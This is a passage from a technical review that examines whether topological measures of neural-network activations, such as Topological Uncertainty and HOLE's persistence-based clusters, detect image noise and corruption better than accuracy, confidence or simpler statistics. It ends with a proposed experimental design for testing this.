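The sorted list omits which connections the tree contains, so an image that activated entirely different units could get the same score if the edge weights were the same. The score also depends on the predicted class. If noise causes the network to classify a cat as a dog, the method compares the image with the average for dogs, and the score may stay low.

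Lacombe and colleagues present the score as a way to examine the whole network instead of only its output. But for their MNIST networks, they used only the last two fully connected layers, so changes in the convolutional layers affected the score only if they reached those two layers.

### Pure noise and unfamiliar pictures

In one experiment, Lacombe and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and gave it images unlike its training data. They compared Topological Uncertainty with the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class. A detector based on confidence flags an image as unfamiliar when the confidence is low.

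The table reports two measures, in percent. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50. The false positive rate is the share of one group that the detector misclassifies when it classifies 95% of the other group correctly.

| Unfamiliar images | AUC, confidence | AUC, Topological Uncertainty | False positives, confidence | False positives, Topological Uncertainty |
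|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 58.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 25.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 18.8 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 54.9 | 86.4 | 93.6 | 65.6 |
| Uniform noise | 31.8 | 80.2 | 91.5 | 59.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 27.6 | 65.8 | 90.6 | 83.6 |
| Textures (DTD) | 32.6 | 57.3 | 90.9 | 90.3 |

Topological Uncertainty detected images of Gaussian noise well but textures only slightly better than chance. Every pixel in the noise images was an independent random value, so the result does not show how the score responds to a photograph with added noise.

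Confidence has an AUC below 50 for four of the six datasets, so the network tended to be more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Reversing the rule, so that high confidence counted as suspicious, would give an AUC of 67.4 for textures, better than Topological Uncertainty. But a user would have to know in advance when to reverse it, since the reversed rule would do worse than chance for handwritten digits.

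The confidence figures may also contain an error. For a network trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, Lacombe and colleagues report that confidence had a false positive rate of 0% but an AUC of only 64. This combination is impossible under the usual definitions, because a detector that classifies 95% of one group correctly and makes no errors on the other has an AUC of at least 95. If the same problem affects the CIFAR-10 results, the advantage of Topological Uncertainty is smaller than it appears in the table.

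### Inverted pixels and blur

Lacombe and colleagues also corrupted the kind of images the network was trained on. They took 1,000 MNIST test digits and inverted n randomly chosen pixels in each, so that a value x became 1 − x, with n ranging from 0 to 500 out of 784 pixels. As n rose, the Topological Uncertainty increased and accuracy fell sharply, while the network's confidence stayed very close to 100%. They show these results as curves, without numerical values.

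Because MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, inverting pixels closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen pixels to black or white at random, which changes a black or white pixel only half the time. The level used in HOLE, p = 0.10, therefore corresponds to about 39 inverted pixels. At n = 392, half the pixels are inverted and almost nothing of the digit remains. Beyond that, the image starts to resemble a noisy negative of the digit, so n = 500 is not simply a stronger corruption than n = 350.

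Under Gaussian blur, Topological Uncertainty rose again, but this time confidence fell along with accuracy, so confidence would also have revealed the problem. The type of corruption therefore affects how much Topological Uncertainty adds to what confidence already shows. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) found that confidence stayed high at every corruption intensity on CIFAR-100C, a corrupted version of a 100-class dataset.

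### Why a good detector must be unstable

Lacombe and colleagues prove a stability bound for their diagrams, which move by at most a constant times the largest change in any pixel. They point out that a small constant is not essential here, unlike in most applications of persistent homology, because the score has to separate unusual images from ordinary ones. To be useful for detecting noise, the score must change when noise is added. Ideally, it would change a great deal and vary little among clean images.

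Noise can raise the score without damaging the classification. In the example with two input units, noise tripled the distance. But if A and B stood for two classes, the total input to A would rise from 7 to 13 and the input to B from −1.6 to −1. The network would still classify the image as A, by a wider margin than without the noise.

Real networks can behave similarly. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2023) compared activation graphs to detect corrupted images. It reliably detected Gaussian blur on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even where the blur barely affected the network's accuracy. Corruption could also be detectable where it barely affects the class clusters. In Athreya and Rosen's experiment, light fog left the clusters indistinguishable from clean ones, but a good detector should still recognise that the pictures are foggy.

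Successful detection therefore does not show that noise breaks up class clusters. The score can also stay the same when the network's response changes, because different connections can be active with the same sorted weights.

### Changes to the graph and the score

Several later methods address weaknesses of Topological Uncertainty. One weakness is that it treats each pair of neighbouring layers separately. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) criticises graphs built this way because they cannot capture interactions between non-adjacent layers.

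*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* introduces a measure based on paths through the whole network. The strength of a path is the weight of its weakest edge, and the measure uses the strongest path between each input pixel and each output class. It builds one maximum spanning tree from these values instead of one per layer. It also standardises the edge weights in each layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so a layer with unusually large weights does not dominate.

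The paper tests whether each method can tell a batch of partly corrupted images from a clean batch. The table shows the percentage of corrupted 100-image MNIST batches that each method detected, averaged over several corruption strengths. Pixel dropout turns random pixels black.

| Method | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Pixel dropout | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological Uncertainty | 37.2 | 21.3 | 62.3 | 12.4 |
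| Topological Uncertainty, standardised layers | 75.1 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 18.5 |
| Deep graph persistence | 79.2 | 64.7 | 58.1 | 20.2 |

Standardising the layers accounts for most of the improvement under Gaussian and uniform noise, and following whole paths adds less. Neither change helps with pixel dropout.

On CIFAR-10, Topological Uncertainty detected Gaussian noise in 31.3% of batches, and deep graph persistence detected it in 50.9%. These rates are low for such strong noise, partly because many images in a corrupted batch were still clean. The noise's standard deviation ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 of the brightness range, so even the weakest setting exceeded the most severe level in CIFAR-10-C.

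Unlike Topological Uncertainty, MAGDiff does not use a spanning tree. It compares every edge weight in one layer with the average for each class, so it can detect when noise shifts activation to different connections of the same strength. Arnal and colleagues tested it on batches of 100 MNIST images, half of them with Gaussian noise. At the second of six noise levels, MAGDiff detected the noise in 29.3% of trials, compared with 0.1% for a test based on the network's output probabilities. At the fourth level, the rates were 93.3% and 17.6%. In early experiments, replacing the edge-by-edge comparison with Topological Uncertainty did not improve the results.

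This advantage depends on the network. *MAGDiff* used convolutional networks, while *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* used simpler, fully connected ones. In the simpler networks, the output probabilities revealed Gaussian noise on MNIST in 65.0% of batches, but MAGDiff revealed it in 51.3%.

### Uncertainty about the network itself

Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the method to Bayesian neural networks, in which each connection has a probability distribution of weights instead of one fixed weight. They draw 30 versions of the network, compute an image's sorted tree weights in each, and measure how much the lists vary. The score is this variance averaged over the layers, so it does not need an average list for each class. To detect a shift, they compare the scores of two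 sets of images, so their test no longer works on a single image.

The experiment used Fashion-MNIST images with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was a third of the brightness range. It compared images whose noise had mean zero with images whose noise had a mean of up to 0.5, and detected a difference more often as the mean rose. Both sets of images had the same amount of random variation, so the experiment measured sensitivity to a change in brightness, not to noise.

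Yeh and Yang also trained networks on noisy images and concluded that weak noise made them more robust, while strong noise could be harmful. Their weak and strong noise again differed only in the mean. They judged robustness by how often their test detected a shift, but a drop in detections is hard to interpret. The network may have learned to ignore the shift, or its scores may vary so much on all images that the shift no longer stands out.

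No published study appears to have tested Topological Uncertainty or these later versions on CIFAR-10-C. Some recent methods for detecting its corruptions don't use topology. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), for example, monitors the entropy of a network's output probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes. It tests this method on all 15 corruptions, using at most 50 clean images for calibration.

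Researchers could also compute the Topological Uncertainty of each image in HOLE's probe sets. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, most images are no longer in the main cluster of their class. If those images also had the highest Topological Uncertainty, the score could help identify such images without comparing them with many others.

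## Whether topology tells more than accuracy and simpler statistics

Measuring accuracy takes one pass through the network and a count of the correct answers. A topological measure takes more work and more choices, so it is worth the trouble only if it reveals something that accuracy doesn't. Athreya and Rosen argue that it reveals damage to representations in finer detail. Their example is the contrast between moderate damage from Gaussian noise and severe damage from salt-and-pepper noise. But accuracy separates these two cases as well (91.5% and 62.0%). The claim needs cases in which the topology changes and accuracy barely does, and four things must be true of them:

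1. The topology differs between two conditions with about the same accuracy.
2. The difference exceeds the normal variation between probe sets.
3. The difference matters, for example because it predicts errors under slightly heavier noise.
4. No simpler statistic shows the same difference.

### The compression test

The best evidence of damage that accuracy misses comes from compressing a network, not from corrupting its images. Athreya and Rosen stored the weights of the vision transformer's linear layers as 8-bit integers, which rounds each weight to one of at most 256 levels. Accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.0%, while homogeneity fell from 0.85 to 0.80 at layer 11 and from 0.71 to 0.61 at layer 10. They conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a compressed network.

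On 200 pictures, these figures mean ten more pictures outside their class's main cluster at layer 11, but only four more errors. In relative terms, however, the error rate grew more, rising by half (from 4% to 6%), while the share of pictures outside the main clusters rose by a third (from 15% to 20%).

The drop in homogeneity is also not much larger than ordinary variation. Between two analyses of the uncompressed network, each averaged over three probe sets, homogeneity differed by 0.02 at layer 11 (0.87 and 0.85) and by 0.06 at layer 10 (0.77 and 0.71). Athreya and Rosen do not report the change within each probe set, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to chance.

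The ResNet-50's cluster flow diagram deteriorated while its accuracy stayed at exactly 89.5%. This would be an even better example if compression caused the deterioration, but the compression applied only to linear layers, and a standard ResNet-50 has just one, the final classifier. Athreya and Rosen took the activations from an earlier layer, which rounding the classifier's weights cannot affect. Unless they modified the network or compressed other layers too, the diagrams must differ for another reason, such as different drawing settings.

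A compressed model can also match the original's accuracy while making different predictions. If compression corrects five errors and introduces five new ones, accuracy stays the same but ten predictions change. Counting changed predictions is easy and might reveal the same damage as the clusters do.

### Corruptions with the same accuracy

HOLE's results on CIFAR-10-C allow a more direct test of whether topology tells more than accuracy under noise, because several pairs of corruptions led to nearly the same accuracy. Homogeneity here means what Athreya and Rosen call per-class purity.

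| Corruptions compared | Accuracy | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severity 3, and fog, severity 5 | 75.2% and 75.8% | 0.57 and 0.53 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1, and JPEG compression, severity 1 | 88.7% and 89.2% | 0.69 and 0.73 |
| Motion blur, severity 3, and JPEG compression, severity 3 | 85.7% and 85.2% | 0.62 and 0.64 |

Homogeneity differs by at most 0.04 within each pair, or eight of 200 pictures, so here it adds little to what accuracy already shows.

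Over all 13 conditions, including clean images, the rank correlation between accuracy and homogeneity is 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the conditions in the same order. A straight-line fit on accuracy accounts for 92% of the variance in homogeneity. This supports the measure's validity, because clusters unrelated to classification would not track accuracy so closely, but it also leaves little room for homogeneity to add information beyond accuracy. Some of this agreement is expected because almost any measure of damage gets worse as severity rises, and all 13 conditions use the same network.

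The most promising exception is motion blur at severity 5. Its accuracy was higher than that of Gaussian noise at severity 3 (81.8% against 75.2%), but its homogeneity was lower (0.52 against 0.57). Blur may have moved many pictures away from their class without pushing them into another. A classifier would still label those pictures correctly, but single linkage would leave them outside the main cluster. The difference in homogeneity is only ten pictures per probe set, so the result needs repeating.

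Compression also damages the network's clusters about as much as its loss of accuracy would predict. Along the fitted line, homogeneity falls by about 0.018 for each percentage point of accuracy. Compression lowered accuracy by two points, which predicts a drop in homogeneity of about 0.035. The actual drop was 0.05, a difference of only 0.015, while the 13 noise results typically lie about 0.05 from the line. Motion blur at severity 1 also lowered accuracy by two points, and it reduced homogeneity by 0.03.

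### What an "accuracy-free" indicator would need

Athreya and Rosen call the topological signature an "accuracy-free indicator" of damage, but measuring homogeneity and selecting the scale both require the true class of every image. Anyone who has those labels and the network's predictions can compute accuracy directly. Homogeneity is more useful where there are no predictions to score, as in a network trained without labels or in the middle layers of a classifier. Even there, it would need to improve on a linear probe.

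Several topological summaries do not need labels for the noisy images:

- the number of components at a scale fixed in advance on clean images
- the total length of the finite H0 bars
- purity and homogeneity calculated with the network's predicted classes instead of the true ones
- paired scores such as NTS, if the clean original of every noisy image is available

The component count looks promising because its rank correlation with accuracy is −0.95 in HOLE's results, although labels probably helped to select the scale. Athreya and Rosen suggest selecting the scale by the largest persistence gap when there are no labels. This would work for the four points at 0, 1, 5 and 6, where the gap of 4 separates the two classes. It could easily fail under strong noise, because the largest gap might separate only one outlier from the other 199 pictures.

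No summary calculated only from the positions of the noisy points can detect every failure, as the example of the swapped cat and truck shows.

### Simpler label-free statistics

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, estimate accuracy from activations without labels or topology. They group the images by predicted class, find the average activation of each group, and measure how far these averages lie from the average of all images. Their Dispersion Score is

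log[(m₁‖μ₁ − μ‖² + … + m_k‖μ_k − μ‖²) / (k − 1)],

where m_j is the number of images in group j, μ_j is the group's average, μ is the overall average, and k is the number of classes.

In the four-point example, the cats average 0.5, the trucks average 5.5, and the overall average is 3. The sum is 4 × 2.5² = 25, so the score is log 25 ≈ 3.2. If noise moves the trucks to 2.1 and 3.1 and the network still labels everything correctly, the score falls to 1.5. The score therefore reflects the narrower gap, while HOLE's best Q does not.

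On CIFAR-10-C, a straight-line fit on the Dispersion Score accounted for 97.2% of the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.972). Xie and colleagues used 19 corruptions at five severities, with 10,000 images in each test set. The 92% for HOLE comes from 13 conditions, 200 images per probe set and a different network, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the Dispersion Score, a short formula that needs no true labels, tracks accuracy at least as well as a topological measure that needs them. Converting the score into an accuracy estimate does require some labelled test sets to fit the line.

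Xie and colleagues also found that the distance between classes tracks accuracy under corruption, but the compactness of each class does not. This seems to conflict with HOLE, where corruption breaks classes into fragments. But some of that fragmentation may reflect smaller gaps between classes rather than looser classes, because HOLE's rule sets a smaller ε to keep classes apart when the gaps shrink.

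A large shift in the cloud of activations does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Xie and colleagues compared a ResNet-50's activations on the training images with its activations on various corrupted test sets, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two clouds. Two test sets had almost the same distance (223.36 and 224.04), but the network's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. A bottleneck distance or RTD score between clean and noisy activations could have the same problem, since it measures how much the cloud changed, not whether the change causes errors.

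Other statistics need only the network's output probabilities. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 of them. Some measure confidence, some measure how widely the predictions spread over the classes, and some combine the two. The nuclear norm, one of the combined measures, is the sum of the singular values of a table in which each row holds one image's class probabilities, divided by a constant that depends on the table's size. With ten classes, the result is 1 if the network is fully confident and uses all classes equally, 0.32 if it confidently gives every image the same label, and 0.1 if it gives every class equal probability for every image.

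Average confidence cannot distinguish the first two cases. The second probably resembles HOLE's ResNet-50 under salt-and-pepper noise. Deng and colleagues found that combined measures generally tracked accuracy best and that the nuclear norm was the most reliable. However, severe class imbalance can make such measures misleading.

### The single-linkage objection

H0 clusters are single-linkage clusters, which raises the question of whether persistent homology adds anything. Athreya and Rosen give three answers. First, they study the whole filtration instead of one fixed set of clusters, so every merge has a persistence with a stability guarantee. Second, they can examine the same activations with several distances. Third, HOLE's main contribution is a set of linked, labelled diagrams for comparing layers, networks and noise.

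The third reply is convincing for HOLE as a visual tool, but the first two are weaker. A single-linkage dendrogram also records the scale of every merge, these scales are equally stable, and single linkage works with any of the same distances. HOLE's numerical results for noise and compression also describe the clusters at one selected scale and do not use the whole filtration.

Persistent homology explains why single-linkage merge scales are stable and extends the analysis to loops, but it does not show that single linkage is the right clustering method for noisy activations. Average linkage merges clusters by the average distance between their members, so one stray image cannot join two classes as easily. Running average linkage on the same activations would show whether the fragmentation depends on single linkage.

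Wang and Hu provide better evidence that merge order can contain information that a common geometric measure misses. They compared the layers of ten small convolutional networks on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Their topological scores, including NTS, changed abruptly at the final pooling layer, while the geometric measure, centered kernel alignment, did not. NTS is therefore a reasonable candidate for comparing clean and noisy activations, but a difference between layers does not show that noise causes hidden damage.

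### Clusterability and robustness across networks

An earlier study, *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021), examines whether clusters in a network's activations on clean images predict how well it will cope with corruption. It covers ten convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained on ImageNet, and clusters their activations with two ordinary methods. K-means divides the points into a set number of groups around their averages. Multicut separates points based on their pairwise distances, without a set number of groups.

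They defined robustness as accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. Their predictor was cluster purity divided by clean accuracy. Its R² with robustness was 0.83 for k-means, 0.71 for multicut, and 0.87 when they multiplied the two purities. Calculating purity requires true labels, but only for clean images.

Clean accuracy is an important baseline because networks with higher clean accuracy tend to do better on other measures too. Clean accuracy alone gives an R² of 0.71, calculated from the study's results. The three oldest designs, AlexNet and two VGG networks, account for much of the correlation because they have low purity and are much less robust than the rest. Without them, R² falls to 0.62 for the combined clusters and 0.46 for clean accuracy. The clusters still do better, but the advantage is uncertain with only nine networks.

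Three networks with almost the same clean accuracy illustrate both the promise and the limits:

| Network | Clean accuracy | K-means purity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A-Mobile | 74.1% | 45.3% | 57.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.6% | 52.1% | 55.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 74.5% | 60.0% | 63.1% |

DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, has the purest clusters and is the most robust, but the other two are in the wrong order.

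Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler predictor, the overlap between distances within classes and distances between classes, but its R² was only 0.27. The Dispersion Score also depends on distances between classes, yet it succeeded. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues compared corruptions within one network, while Ho and colleagues compared different networks. Comparisons between networks need measures that do not depend on scale, but the overlap is a difference between raw distances, so doubling all of a network's activations would double it without changing any clusters.

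The study supports the idea that clusters contain information about robustness beyond clean accuracy. But it used ordinary clustering, so it gives no reason to prefer persistent homology.

### Loops and mislabelled training images

Scale is also a central problem in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, which examines loops. Researchers gave random labels to 25% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained ResNet-18 networks on the resulting dataset, with eight random seeds for each setting. They compared 300 mislabelled images with 300 correctly labelled ones inside the same network. Their main measure was total loop persistence, which is the sum of the lengths of the H1 bars, excluding bars shorter than 1% of the longest.

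The groups did not differ detectably at epoch 10, after ten passes through the training data. By epoch 50, the mislabelled images had higher values on every measure:

| Mislabelled relative to correctly labelled | 25% selected | 50% selected |
|---|---|---|
| Total loop persistence | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Loop persistence divided by H0 persistence | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Loop persistence divided by the cloud's diameter | 1.44 | 1.46 |
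| Number of loops | 1.24 | 1.36 |

The direction was the same for all eight seeds, except one on the diameter measure in the 25% setting. At this point the networks predicted the wrong training label for only 7–11% of the mislabelled images and still predicted the original class for 71–79%. The loops therefore changed while the predictions showed little sign that the networks had learned the wrong labels. This is better evidence for hidden change than the compression test, because the result holds across separately trained networks and does not depend on scale.

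However, a control experiment suggests that the positions and spread of the classes, which are much easier to calculate than loops, might account for the whole effect. The researchers replaced each class with random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, then measured how much more loop persistence the real activations had than the random points. This excess did not differ detectably between mislabelled and correctly labelled images. The two groups of images also contained different mixtures of classes.

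The researchers also tried to estimate the share of images selected for relabelling from a single statistic at epoch 10, using five combinations of dataset and network. The mean activation norm, which is the average length of the activation vectors, had an average R² of 0.936, compared with 0.908 for total loop persistence. The gap widened when they left out networks trained entirely on random labels, with R² falling to 0.892 for the norm and 0.729 for loop persistence. These values measure how well the statistics fit the same training runs, not how well they predict new ones.

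With all runs included, rescaling every activation vector to length 1 before computing the loops reduced their average R² to 0.606. Much of the information in the raw loops therefore seems to come from the size of the activations. But on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors, the rescaled loops had a correlation of 0.936 with the error rate, compared with 0.302 for the raw loops.

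These ratios don't predict how grain or blur would affect a loop. Wrong labels change the network's weights during training while the images stay clean, and the effect can take many epochs to appear. Image noise changes the input to a trained network with fixed weights, so it acts in a single pass.

Both kinds of noise raise the problem of scale, because they can change the length of the activation vectors. Cosine distance removes the effect of a uniform change in length, as does dividing loop persistence by H0 persistence or by the cloud's diameter. Even so, noise studies should report the mean activation norm, because it might predict accuracy loss just as well as the clusters do.

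### A decisive comparison

The best test would be whether topology improves predictions of accuracy loss that simpler statistics already make. It could use the following design:

1. Train several networks of each of several architectures, with different random seeds.
2. Save corrupted versions of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with several strengths of each noise type and equal noise energy across types, and give every network the same files.
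3. For each network and noise level, record accuracy, changed predictions, average confidence, the nuclear norm, the Dispersion Score and the mean activation norm.
4. Cluster the same activations with k-means and average linkage, and record purity and homogeneity.
5. Compute scale-free topological measures, both at a scale fixed on clean images and at one selected again for each noise level.
6. Fit one prediction model to the simpler statistics and another to the same statistics plus topology.
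7. Compare the two models' errors on networks and corruption types that neither model has seen.

The training data must exclude every network and corruption type used for testing. Neighbouring severities of one corruption give similar results in the same network, so a random split would put near-copies of the test cases in the training data. HOLE's 13 conditions would count as a single network because they all come from one. Training five architectures ten times each would give 50 networks.

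The models should predict how much more accuracy a network loses when the noise increases by one step. Suppose two networks both classify 90% of images correctly at some noise level, but one has much more fragmented classes. If the fragmentation reflects damage that doesn't yet affect accuracy, that network should lose more accuracy at the next level. A second version of the test could withhold the labels of the noisy images and use the models to estimate accuracy at the current noise level.

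A lower error for the model with topology would show that topology adds information. If average-linkage clusters gave the same improvement, the useful information would be in the clusters, and finding it would not require persistent homology. Loops would need a separate test on images known to form a loop.
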